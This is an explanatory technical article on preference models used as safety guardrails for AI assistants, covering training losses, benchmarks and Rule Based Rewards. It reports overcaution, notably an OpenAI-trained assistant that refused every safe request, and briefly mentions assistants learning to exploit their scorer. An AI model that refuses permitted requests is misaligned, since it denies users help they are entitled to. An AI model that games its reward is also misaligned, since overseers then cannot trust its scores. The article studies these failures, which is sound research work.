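# Preference models as guardrails on AI assistants: how they are built, what they reward, and where they fit in a safety pipeline

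## What a preference model is and where it can act as a guardrail

A preference model is a neural network that scores an AI assistant's answers. An answer gets a higher score if people, or another model applying written rules, would tend to prefer it to the alternatives. Many papers call the network a reward model because it is best known for supplying the reward in an assistant's training. The network is separate from the assistant, and a developer can also run it on each new answer after training to decide what the user sees. In both roles it can serve as a guardrail, a component outside the assistant that limits which answers are rewarded or reach the user.

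### How developers make a chat assistant

An AI assistant is a large language model built in three phases. In the first, pretraining, a network processes an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and its parameters are adjusted until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025) illustrates this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that had only been pretrained, named George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the deadline of an internet gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which had also been through the later phases, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

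The next stage is fine-tuning on examples. The model still learns to predict the next token, but only from questions and instructions paired with suitable answers, and it picks up the format of a helpful reply. Reinforcement learning then works on whole answers. The assistant generates several answers to a prompt, a signal called the reward scores them, and an update to the parameters makes the tokens of the better-scoring answers more likely. A reward can also mark an answer as one to avoid, which an example cannot do.

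The main reward is the signal that drives most of this third phase, and it need not come from a preference model. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a current Amazon recipe that has one fine-tuning stage, on about nine million examples, followed by seven stages of reinforcement learning. The early stages reward things a program can verify, such as correct answers to reasoning problems and working code. In a later stage, a language model grades answers against a rubric. The preference reward comes last because the team saw the most risk there that the assistant would learn to exploit the scorer. That final stage still improved answers to open-ended requests in ways no program could check, raising the win rate on the Arena-Hard v2 benchmark from 83.1 to 89.1 per cent on hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 per cent in creative writing.

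A main reward built from task checks does not measure safety. A test suite checks whether a program runs, so a working program gets full marks even if the request for it was harmful. Training for safety therefore requires another signal.

### What the score measures

A preference model usually starts as a language model. Developers add a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the last token into a single number, the score. They then train the model on pairs of answers so that the preferred answer gets the higher score. In formulas, *x* stands for the prompt, *y* for the answer and *r*(*x*, *y*) for the score.

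A preference model's score measures different things depending on what people were asked when they compared the answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two sets of comparisons collected at the AI company Anthropic. For the first, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary text tasks and picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. For the second, they tried to provoke the assistant into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. A model trained on the first set outputs a helpfulness score, and one trained on the second outputs a safety score if the preferences are reversed so that less harmful answers score higher.

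Suppose a user asks which household cleaners must never be mixed. The table gives four possible answers with invented scores between 0 and 1.

| Answer | Content | Helpfulness score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A clear warning, with reasons | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| B | An explanation of how to make the gas on purpose | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| C | A flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| D | Vague advice | 0.4 | 0.9 |

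Most people would want A, yet neither score ranks it first. B, the most detailed answer, scores highest on helpfulness, and C, which contains nothing that could do harm, scores highest on safety. The two scores rank only one of the six pairs the same way (A beats D on both). The example exaggerates a real conflict. Bai and colleagues found that a preference model trained mainly on one of the two qualities did much worse than chance at judging the other. Training on a mixture of both datasets largely fixed this, and larger models handled the mixture better.

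The example uses a scale from 0 to 1 for convenience. As Lambert explains, training on comparisons determines only the differences between scores. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the model's predictions about which answer people prefer.

### Three tools that resemble it

Safety classifiers are the guardrails most often confused with preference models. A safety classifier labels a text safe or unsafe under a written policy, without comparing answers. The prompt for Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifier, reproduced in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), lists 14 categories of unsafe content to check the assistant's messages against, from violent crimes to abuse of a code interpreter. Such a check should flag answer B and pass A, C and D alike. It should not distinguish the useful warning from the refusal, since both comply with the policy.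 A classifier's label alone is therefore not enough to pick the best of several acceptable answers, but this is not a defect in a tool that *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes as the last line of defence against harmful output.

A classifier can also produce a number, which blurs the boundary between classifiers and preference models. The safety reward in *ThinkSafe* (2026) is the probability that a guard model assigns to the word "safe", divided by the combined probability of "safe" and "unsafe". If "safe" had a probability of 0.6 and "unsafe" 0.2, the reward would be 0.75. A training run can use this number as it would a preference model's score. But the number measures the guard model's confidence that an answer is safe, so two plainly safe answers will both score near 1 however much they differ in quality.

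A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that is given an answer and instructions for grading it, and writes a verdict or a score. The rubric-based grader in the Amazon recipe is an example. A developer can change the judge's criteria by editing its prompt, whereas changing a preference model's criteria, which are stored in its parameters, takes new comparisons and more training. The judge has to generate text, which usually takes more computation than producing a single score. Some safety classifiers have become more like judges by reasoning before they give a label. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) reports that such guardrails clearly outperform those that classify in a single pass, but are considerably slower.

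A system prompt is text that the developer places before the conversation, and the assistant processes it along with the user's question. Unlike a preference model, it outputs no score, and it cannot stop an answer. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested an early form made up of 14 invented conversations (about 4,600 words) in which an assistant behaves well. In automatic tests, the prompted models produced less toxic text and chose better between answers. But when Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had crowdworkers try to draw harmful replies from several kinds of assistant, the prompted models were not significantly harder to break than plain ones. These were language models without further training, so the result may not apply to current assistants, whose developers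 train them to follow system prompts.

### The four points of action

*Choosing among finished answers.* The assistant draws *N* answers to the same prompt. The preference model takes the prompt with each answer in turn and outputs *N* scores, and a line of ordinary code returns the answer with the highest one:

*y*\* = the *yᵢ* with the largest *r*(*x*, *yᵢ*), for *i* = 1, …, *N*

This is best-of-*N*, also known as rejection sampling. With the four answers above, the helpfulness score alone would select B and the safety score alone would select C. The plain sum of the two selects A, at 1.75, ahead of D (1.3), C (1.1) and B (1.0). The procedure always returns one of the draws, so if every draw were a variant of B, the user would get the least bad variant.

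*Withholding an answer.* The check takes a single finished answer and a threshold, the lowest score at which an answer may go out. It returns either that answer or a fallback, such as a short apology or a standard safety notice. With a threshold of 0.5 on the safety score, the check blocks B and passes the other three. At 0.05 it also passes B, which is a false acceptance. At 0.97 it blocks A and D as well as B, so the flat refusal is the only one of the four answers a user could see. This is over-refusal, because the question had a safe answer.

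Choosing the best of several answers to one question only requires scores that rank them correctly. Withholding answers that score below a fixed threshold requires more, because the same threshold applies to every question. A score of 0.5 has to mean roughly the same thing for cleaning products as for tax advice, and comparisons between answers to the same prompt do not guarantee that. Developers can also combine the two methods. Dropping every answer that scores below 0.5 on safety and then choosing the most helpful of the rest again selects A.

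The preference model can also steer an answer while the assistant is still writing it. At each step, it takes the prompt, the text so far and a few possible continuations, which may be single tokens or longer stretches. It then chooses one of them or changes their probabilities, and this repeats until the answer ends. In principle, this could turn the assistant away from B after a sentence or two, so it wouldn't have to write the whole answer and then discard it.

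However, A and B might open with the same sentence. A score for that sentence would have to reflect how the answer is likely to continue, and a standard preference model scores a finished answer at its last token. Lambert describes related models that score every token, or every step in a chain of reasoning, but they are usually trained to predict whether a solution is correct. Steering for safety needs either a scorer suited to fragments or a way to estimate how each fragment would end.

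*Adding to the reward in training.* The inputs are now a large set of prompts, the answers that the assistant samples during training, and the main reward for each. The preference model contributes a safety score, and a weight λ sets how much it counts:

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*<sub>main</sub>(*x*, *y*) + λ · *r*<sub>safety</sub>(*x*, *y*)

Training changes the assistant's parameters. If helpfulness is the main reward and λ is 0, B gets the highest reward of the four answers, so training makes answers like B more common. If λ is 1, the totals equal the plain sum above, so A gets the highest reward and B the lowest.

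Ganguli and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation during training and little afterwards, while the reverse is true of drawing and ranking many answers. Training makes a bad answer less likely, but the preference model may no longer be running once training ends, and then nothing checks each answer before it reaches the user. A threshold on the preference model's score can block a bad answer that the assistant still produces, provided the score is right. A developer can combine training with a threshold.

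### Origins in the dialogue assistants of 2021 and 2022

Most of these uses took shape within about two years at Anthropic, Google and DeepMind. In 2021 Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed using models that rank human preferences as filters and, more powerfully, as the reward for reinforcement learning. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) at Google discarded candidate replies whose predicted safety fell below a threshold and ranked the rest for quality, with sensibleness counting three times as much as specificity or interestingness. The same model wrote and scored the replies, and it learned to score from ratings of single replies instead of comparisons, so it was not a preference model in the strict sense. Later in 2022 Bai and colleagues trained Anthropic's assistant against preference-model scores, with fresh human comparisons roughly every week, and Ganguli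 and colleagues used the same kind of model to pick the least harmful of 16 answers. DeepMind's assistant Sparrow combined the two uses. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained one model on raters' preferences and another on breaches of written rules, and used both to select among eight answers and to reward the assistant in training.

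## How the model is trained and what its score means

### Collecting the comparisons

A preference model learns from choices between answers. When Bai and colleagues collected data at Anthropic, a crowdworker chatted with an assistant and saw two possible answers at each of its turns. The worker picked one, and the conversation continued from there. Each pick produced one comparison, made up of a prompt (the whole conversation so far), a chosen answer and a rejected one. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

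Workers compared pairs of answers through two nearly identical interfaces, one for helpfulness and one for harm. In the harm interface, they chose the more harmful answer. The first batch had 44,000 comparisons on helpfulness and 42,000 on harm. Later batches, which came from stronger assistants, added 74,000 on helpfulness but only 2,000 on harm, so nearly all the harm data come from the project's earliest assistant.

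Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred an answer. The team dropped comparisons with the weakest mark and gave all the others equal weight, so a strong preference counts the same as a modest one in training. It mostly let workers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. When Anthropic's researchers labelled some of the same pairs, they agreed with the workers only about 63 per cent of the time. Some of the human errors were also systematic. Workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work, because few of them checked the links.

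Asking workers to choose the more harmful answer created a problem that the team noticed only later. Each choice made the conversation more harmful, so after the first turn the data held almost no examples of a good reply to a harmful request. A model could learn from the data what to avoid, but not how to explain the problem with a request or talk the user out of it. Bai and colleagues advised others to have workers choose the better answer instead, although in early trials some workers got confused when they had to provoke harm and reward harmlessness at the same time.

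### From a language model to a single number

The layer that turns the language model's internal state into a score is very small. In the largest model that Askell and colleagues used, with 52 billion parameters, that state is a list of 8,192 numbers. The layer, known as the scoring head, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

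Here *z* is the internal state and *w* is the head's weights. Training adjusts *w* and the rest of the network together. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) still describe this as the standard design in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*.

Askell and colleagues got better results when they put a special token at the end of every text and computed the score there. They suggest this helped because one or two extra words can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and because without an end marker the model has to produce a sensible score at every point where the text might stop.

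They also added a stage between ordinary pretraining and training on human comparisons, using millions of pairs from public sources, such as higher- and lower-rated answers on the question site Stack Exchange and Wikipedia edits reverted as suspected vandalism. The extra stage helped most when human comparisons were scarce. Surprisingly, it worked better when the team discarded the ranking and trained the model only to label one text "good" and the other "bad". The advantage over ranked pairs averaged about 5 points of accuracy with 500 human comparisons and 2 points with 5,000.

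Their explanation is that a detailed ranking learned from one source can conflict with the ranking people want later, and the model then has to unlearn it. To test this, they made up a ranking of 676 two-letter symbols and pretrained models on increasingly scrambled versions of it. The more scrambled the version, the more examples a model needed to learn the original ranking, and beyond a certain point pretraining was worse than no pretraining.

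### The Bradley–Terry loss

Training needs a rule that converts two scores into a prediction about which answer a person will choose. Nearly all preference models use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. The probability that a person prefers answer *A* to answer *B* is

*P*(*A* preferred to *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(*B*) − *r*(*A*)))

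If *A* scores 2 and *B* scores 0, this gives 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 88 per cent. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

*L* = log(1 + e^(*r*(rejected) − *r*(chosen)))

If the model scores response *A* at 2 and response *B* at 0, the loss is log(1 + e⁻²) = 0.127 when the person chose *A* and 2.127 when the person chose *B*.

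| Gap between the scores | Predicted chance that people choose the higher-scoring answer | Loss if they do | Loss if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 4.018 |

Each training step widens or narrows the gap between the two answers' scores, in proportion to the probability the model gave the other label. At a gap of 2, a label that agrees with the model widens the gap with a weight of 0.12, and a label that disagrees narrows it with a weight of 0.88. Over many labels, these changes cancel out when the predicted probability matches the share of people who choose each answer. If 70 per cent of people prefer *A*, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85.

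Small gaps between scores can therefore be correct. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) found that the gaps in models trained on Anthropic's data clustered around zero, and took this as a sign that the models could not tell good answers from bad. They had GPT-4 grade how much better each chosen answer was, and changed the loss so that the chosen answer had to outscore the rejected one by a margin based on that grade. With a required margin of 1, scores of 2 and 0 give a loss of 0.313 instead of 0.127. Accuracy on the Anthropic test set rose only from 60.8 to 61.7 per cent. Part of the clustering may reflect how often people disagree. Anthropic's researchers and its workers agreed 63 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.5.

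A single score per answer also cannot represent circular preferences. People may prefer *A* to *B* for following instructions, *B* to *C* for honesty, and *C* to *A* for helpfulness. Any three scores will get at most two of these pairs right. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tested this on four datasets built from circular preferences. Bradley–Terry models reached between 50 and 63 per cent, while a model that represents each answer by several numbers reached 100 per cent on all four. The datasets were designed so that a single score would fail, so the result does not show how often the problem arises with real users.

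### The missing zero point

Both formulas use only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the results. With scores of 12 and 10 instead of 2 and 0, the predicted probability is still 88 per cent and the loss is still 0.127.

This constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because no comparison links the scores for one question to those for another, and this is a more serious problem for a guardrail. Suppose a safe and an unsafe answer to a question about cleaning products score 2 and 0. Two answers to a question about explosives, both dangerous but one slightly less so, score 5 and 3. Both pairs have a gap of 2, so the loss is equally low for each. Yet a threshold of 1 blocks the unsafe answer about cleaning products and lets both answers about explosives through.

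Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, conclude that a model trained on pairs of answers can rank answers but cannot determine whether any of them is acceptable. They propose letting the people who label the data reject all the answers they are shown.

In practice, the scores are less arbitrary than the mathematics allows, because one network scores every prompt and tends to give similar texts similar scores. Bai and colleagues ran their preference models on an outside collection of conversations in which each chatbot reply was labeled harmful or not harmful. The harmful replies scored significantly lower, even though the replies answered many different prompts. The absolute score therefore carries some information, but a difference between groups does not give a developer a dependable cut-off for single answers. The loss also does not keep the scale fixed when someone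 retrains the model. To compare several preference models, Bai and colleagues first had to subtract each model's average score on a common set of texts.

### Training on safe and unsafe labels

Pointwise training avoids the problem by dropping the comparison. A person labels one answer at a time, with *s* = 1 for safe and *s* = 0 for unsafe, and the model converts its score into a probability that the answer is safe:

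*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*r*(*x*, *y*)))

*L* = −[*s* · log *p* + (1 − *s*) · log(1 − *p*)]

This loss is called cross-entropy. The first line is the Bradley–Terry formula with the second answer's score fixed at 0. A score of 2 again means 88 per cent, which is now the probability that this answer is safe. The loss is 0.127 if the label is "safe" and 2.127 if it is "unsafe". Adding 10 to every score now changes the loss. An unsafe answer that scored 2 would score 12, with a loss of about 12, so training would pull the scores back down. A score of 0 therefore has a fixed meaning, which is a 50 per cent probability that the answer is safe.

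That meaning depends on the mix of labels in the training set. Unsafe answers are rare in ordinary use, so developers often collect extra ones. Suppose half the training answers are unsafe, but only one in ten of the answers the guardrail will check are. By the correction that Rho and Lee derive for their own model, every score would then be too low by log 9, or about 2.2. An answer with even odds of being safe would score −2.2, which the formula converts to a 10 per cent chance of being safe, and the guardrail would block many safe answers. A developer who knows both proportions can add the 2.2 back to each score.

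The pointwise loss gives the score a fixed zero but, like a safety classifier's label, does not separate a useful warning from a flat refusal. It suits a guardrail that withholds answers. If the guardrail chooses among answers instead, pairwise training is a better fit. Askell and colleagues used the pairwise loss even for tasks such as judging whether code is correct, where they thought predicting "correct" or "incorrect" directly would be more natural, because it let them compare all their tasks on the same basis.

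### One joint model or two separate ones

A developer with comparisons on both helpfulness and harm can train one model on everything or a separate model on each set. But a joint model has to learn from two sets that favour conflicting responses, as the cleaning-product example in the previous section showed. To measure how much the mixture matters, Bai and colleagues kept the total at 42,000 comparisons and changed the share of each kind in steps of ten percentage points. They also gave the harm comparisons up to ten times the weight in the loss. Going from equal to tenfold weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 per cent in their smallest model, with 13 million parameters, and by 1.5 per cent in the 52-billion-parameter model.

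Bai and colleagues suggest that a joint model may first identify the kind of conversation and then score the answer by the matching standard. If so, size helps because larger models are better at identifying the conversation. It would also mean that a model that misidentifies the conversation applies the wrong standard. If a harmful request were worded like an ordinary question, the model would score the answers for helpfulness and could rank the most detailed dangerous answer highest.

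Using separate models for safety and helpfulness makes it clear why an answer scored low, whereas a low score from a joint model could mean the answer is dangerous or merely vague. A developer can also set a threshold on the safety score alone and change the balance between the two scores later without retraining either model. However, the developer has to run two networks on each answer and decide how to combine their outputs. Meta's Llama 2, DeepSeek-R1 and the research method Safe RLHF all use a separate safety model.

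### Labels written by an AI

The labels need not come from people. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic project, used an AI to judge harmlessness and kept human comparisons for helpfulness. In this kind of labelling, a language model gets a written principle, a prompt and two answers, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. The preference model then trains on that choice as it would on a crowdworker's. The team also trained models on human harmlessness labels for comparison.

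A labelling model can also give a probability instead of a plain choice. If it puts 80 per cent on *A*, the Bradley–Terry loss can use 0.8 as its target, which makes the target gap between the two scores log(0.8/0.2), about 1.4. This restores some of the information about strength of preference that Anthropic discarded in its first collection.

AI labels make the standard explicit. The crowdworkers of 2022 applied their own unwritten ideas of harm, whereas a developer using AI labels can publish a list of principles, change one and relabel the whole dataset at little cost. When people disagree at random, the gaps between scores shrink, but the better answer usually still scores higher. A labelling model that misapplies a principle, however, tends to do so the same way every time, and the preference model learns the mistake as if it were the rule. More labels from the same source don't correct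 this, so someone still has to check a sample by hand.

### Accuracy and calibration

The simplest test of a preference model is its accuracy on comparisons held back from training, which is the share in which it gives the chosen answer the higher score. Guessing gives 50 per cent. In 2022 Anthropic's final preference model reached 74 per cent on comparisons from the earliest assistant, 70 per cent on those from assistants that used best-of-*N*, and 67 per cent on those from assistants trained with reinforcement learning. A preference model becomes less reliable as the assistant improves because the differences between answers get subtler.

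More data and larger networks improved accuracy slowly. For helpfulness alone, Bai and colleagues fitted a formula that gives an accuracy of 72 per cent for a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 80,000 comparisons. The model is scored on predicting one particular worker's choice, and people often disagree about these pairs, so accuracy in the low seventies is not as poor as it looks next to that of most classifiers. On a separate test with more clear-cut answers, which Askell and colleagues had written to cover helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the 2022 preference model reached 86 per cent, compared with a reported human average of 75 per cent.

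A preference model is well calibrated if people choose the higher-scoring answer as often as the formula predicts from the score gap. For pairs with a gap of 1, they should choose it 73 per cent of the time, and for pairs with a gap of 2, 88 per cent. Bai and colleagues found that models trained only on helpfulness were very well calibrated. Joint models were slightly underconfident, meaning that people chose the higher-scoring answer a little more often than predicted. Calibration was worse at high scores, where there was little training data.

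Good calibration does not give scores the zero point they lack, because it too concerns only the differences between scores. It is also an average over many pairs. Duan and colleagues object that an ordinary preference model outputs one fixed number with no indication of its uncertainty, so a score on unfamiliar material looks the same as a score on material that appeared thousands of times in training. They replace the model's fixed internal state with a probability distribution, which lets it represent uncertainty about a particular answer.

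### What RewardBench 2 measures

Accuracy figures from different papers are rarely comparable because each team tests on its own data. *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used common test, consists of prompts covering chat, reasoning and safety, each with one chosen and one rejected answer. It became less useful as models improved. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results when used to train an assistant. Other teams built harder tests. One listed in the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) is RM-Bench, which checks whether a model's scores respond to small changes in content but not to differences in style.

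*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor, has 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six parts, the model must score the one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25 per cent. The sixth part, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well there if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and gives the right answers similar scores. The table shows some of the published results, in per cent.

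| Model | Type | Average | Safety | Precise instructions | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1, 8B) | Preference model | 84.1 | 96.7 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit (Qwen 2.5, 72B) | Language-model judge | 82.1 | 91.3 | 54.4 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language-model judge | 79.5 | 88.1 | 61.9 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Language-model judge | 76.5 | 89.5 | 41.9 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Reward (Gemma 2, 27B, v0.2) | Preference model | 75.3 | 96.9 | 37.5 | 81.8 |

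Safety is one of the easier parts of the test. All 21 models in the published list of leaders score between 88 and 97 per cent on it. Six of them are language-model judges, and 13 of the other 15 score higher than all six. Google and Anthropic have since replaced those judges with much stronger models, so the comparison is out of date on the judges' side. The test is still in use, for example in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which evaluates new judging methods on it.

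A safety score of 96.7 per cent means about 15 errors on 450 prompts. Malik and colleagues describe a test that sets one answer that declines the request against three that comply, so a model that always favoured refusals would get nearly everything right. The score is evidence that a model can recognise when an assistant should refuse, but it provides little evidence about over-refusal. The first RewardBench included safety pairs where the assistant should refuse and others where it should not.

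### How well the benchmark predicts usefulness

The benchmark is a good guide to how well a preference model chooses among finished answers. Malik and colleagues had a small assistant write 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests, and each of 113 preference models picked the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a model's benchmark average and the quality of its picks was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The tests covered mathematics, programming, reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction-following and general chat, but not safety, so the correlation does not show that a high safety score leads to safer picks.

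The benchmark score predicts much less about how well a preference model works in training. Malik and colleagues used 17 preference models as the reward for the same small assistant, which started with an average of 54.1 on nine tests. Very weak preference models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 produced similar assistants, averaging around 60 on the tests. The match between the preference model and the assistant mattered more. When the two were built from different language models or trained on different kinds of prompts, results dropped sharply, and some of the highest-scoring preference models barely improved the assistant. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply a leading preference model's training recipe to their own assistant's base model instead of downloading the finished preference model.

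The benchmark gives almost no guidance on when to withhold an answer, because it only compares answers to the same prompt. If we picked a random number for each of the 1,865 prompts and added it to the scores of all that prompt's answers, every benchmark result would stay the same, but any fixed threshold would become useless. Testing a threshold requires individually labeled answers. Rho and Lee use two measures based on such labels: the share of passed answers that are acceptable, and the share of unacceptable answers that pass.

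## What the model rewards and what it penalises

### The intended targets

A preference model used as a guardrail should reward help the user can act on, honesty (including about uncertainty), and answers that decline a harmful request or redirect it to something safe. It should penalise dangerous detail, abuse, refusals of harmless requests, and lecturing the user. The preference model has to penalise the last two because a safety classifier passes both.

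A label that records only which answer is "less harmful" cannot express all of this. In the earlier question about household cleaners, answer A names the products that must never be mixed, and a reader with bad intentions could use that list. Answer D gives vague advice that someone might misunderstand. Answer C, the flat refusal, carries neither risk, so a labeller would choose it over both. Each choice is defensible, but together they teach the model that refusing is the best reply to a question about household safety. If the labeller had to pick the answer that helps this user most without helping anyone do harm, A would come first and C last.

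Better instructions for annotators do not solve the problem if the examples are unbalanced. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a case at OpenAI in which experienced annotators rated four answers to each prompt from 1 to 7 under detailed guidelines, and the team trained a preference model on the ratings. The first assistant trained against that model had a perfect safety result but refused every safe request in the evaluation set. Only a third of the data for safe requests included a badly rated refusal, so the preference model had seen three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The safety data made up only 1 per cent of all comparisons. To repair the data, the team replaced one of the weaker answers to each safe request with a refusal.

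### Rule Based Rewards

Mu and colleagues propose skipping the comparisons and putting the rules directly into the reward. The method starts from a content policy, which sorts requests into categories, and a behaviour policy, which assigns each category one of three types of answer. The experiments covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm.

| Type of answer | Typical request | Ideal answer | Lowers the rating |
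|---|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | Write malware | A short apology and a statement that the assistant can't help | Criticising the user, citing a policy, adding further content |
| Soft refusal | Name a method of self-harm | An apology that acknowledges the user's feelings, gentle encouragement to seek help, no method | Insults, urgent commands, prescribing solutions |
| Compliance | Classify a hateful text | A complete and accurate response | Refusing, citing a policy, claiming human feelings |

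The team then broke these descriptions into 21 propositions, yes-or-no statements about an answer such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". DeepMind's Sparrow also used separate rules, but people labelled the breaches. Here a language model, the grader, reads the conversation, the answer and the proposition. Its probability of replying "yes" instead of "no" becomes a feature, a number between 0 and 1. Language models judge one narrow statement more accurately than they rate an answer against a whole policy. The grader still has to be good, because on 518 answers that the researchers labelled by hand, the largest grader was right 94 per cent of the time and the smallest 44 per cent.

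Further features combine the propositions into five classes, which run from "ideal" to "disallowed". Each feature φ gets a weight *w*, and the weighted sum is added to the score of a preference model trained on helpfulness alone:

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*<sub>help</sub>(*x*, *y*) + *w*₁φ₁(*x*, *y*) + … + *w*ₙφₙ(*x*, *y*)

To find the weights, the researchers had a language model write four answers of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with the disallowed content. The weights then minimise a loss that is zero only when the better answer of a pair leads by at least 1:

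*L* = max(0, 1 + *R*(worse) − *R*(better))

Suppose the helpfulness model gives 2.0 to working malware and 1.2 to a polite refusal. The grader puts the probability of disallowed content at 0.95 for the malware and 0.02 for the refusal. If this probability has a weight of 0, the malware scores higher and the loss is 1.8. A weight of −1 brings the totals to 1.05 for the malware and 1.18 for the refusal. The order is now right, but the gap is too small, and the loss is 0.87. At −3 the totals are −0.85 and 1.14, and the loss is zero.

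There are at most 23 weights per type of answer, so fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. A developer could also choose the weights by hand, but in Mu and colleagues' trials this generally led to more over-refusal.

The researchers compared three large assistants with the same helpfulness data. One had no safety data, one had the repaired human safety comparisons, and one had the rules. The table shows the results in per cent.

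| Safety signal in training | Answers free of disallowed content | Safe requests answered | Answers free of disallowed content, unsafe prompts from real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6 | 98.1 | 69.3 |
| Human comparisons | 100.0 | 84.7 | 99.8 |
| Rule Based Rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 96.0 |

For the first two columns, members of the research team rated answers to 353 prompts without knowing which assistant had written them. The rules reduced over-refusal from 15.3 to 3.0 per cent. When a test question asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball, the assistant trained on human comparisons refused, while the one trained with the rules explained the tactics.

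The last column shows the drawback of training with rules. On unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, 4.0 per cent of the rule-trained assistant's answers contained disallowed content, compared with 0.2 per cent for the assistant trained on human comparisons. The grader that produced these figures uses the same propositions as the training, but Meta's Llama Guard 2 classifier gave similar results, with 4.8 against 1.2 per cent. Mu and colleagues summarise the human ratings with an F1 score, an average that drops sharply if either safety or usefulness is low. The rule-trained assistant scored 97.1 and the one trained on human comparisons 91.7. But the assistant with no safety data scored 95.8, which ranks it above the one trained on human comparisons, even though the latter never produced disallowed content in that test. A developer who considers a dangerous answer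 far worse than a needless refusal would rank the three differently.

The rules can also make an overcautious preference model less so. When the team added them to the model trained on human safety comparisons, over-refusal in a medium-sized assistant fell by 16 percentage points. The rules suit behaviour that can be broken into easily judged statements, and Mu and colleagues expect more difficulty with subjective tasks such as writing a good essay.

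Later work, such as Amazon's 2026 recipe with its rubric grader, keeps the written criteria but changes how they are used to calculate the reward. OpenAI's safe-completion training rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy. When a policy change adds a category, Rule Based Rewards can require new propositions, new grader prompts and newly fitted weights.

### Scoring with the policy as an input

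A preference model can avoid much of that work if it takes the policy as input, along with the conversation and the answer. A children's publisher and a crime novelist could then use the same model with different rules. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) presents one such model, the Configurable Safety Reward Model, built at Johns Hopkins University and Meta. It starts from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and outputs a safe or unsafe label and a score between 0 and 1.

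It is hard to make the model depend on the rules it is given, because the training data could teach it one general idea of harm instead. Jiang and colleagues started with about 380,000 labelled examples from public safety datasets and added 260,000 with altered policies. For a given conversation, a language model wrote one new rule that the answer would break and one that it would not. The researchers inserted or left out these rules, dropped others at random, and derived the label from the rules that remained. The same answer could then be labelled safe in one example and unsafe in another, so the answer alone no longer determined the label.

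The researchers also wanted the score to reflect how serious a violation is. For a category such as violence, a language model listed typical violations, ordered them by severity and wrote guidelines of increasing strictness. A lenient guideline might ban only the worst items on the list. An answer should look safer under the lenient guideline than under the strict one, which gives a pair for training. Because language models do not always write the guideline they were asked for, the researchers kept a pair only if a statistical test made them confident that more than 95 per cent of the conversations that broke the lenient guideline also broke the strict one. They then checked 100 of the remaining pairs by hand and agreed with the intended order in 85.

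The researchers tested how closely the model follows the policy by changing single rules. With a strict rule in place, the model labelled 84 per cent of the violating answers unsafe. When they deleted the rule, the figure fell only to 72 per cent. When they replaced it with a rule that explicitly allowed the content, the figure fell to 14 per cent, and labels for other categories hardly changed. The model applies common safety norms to anything the policy does not cover, so a developer who wants to permit something has to say so in the policy.

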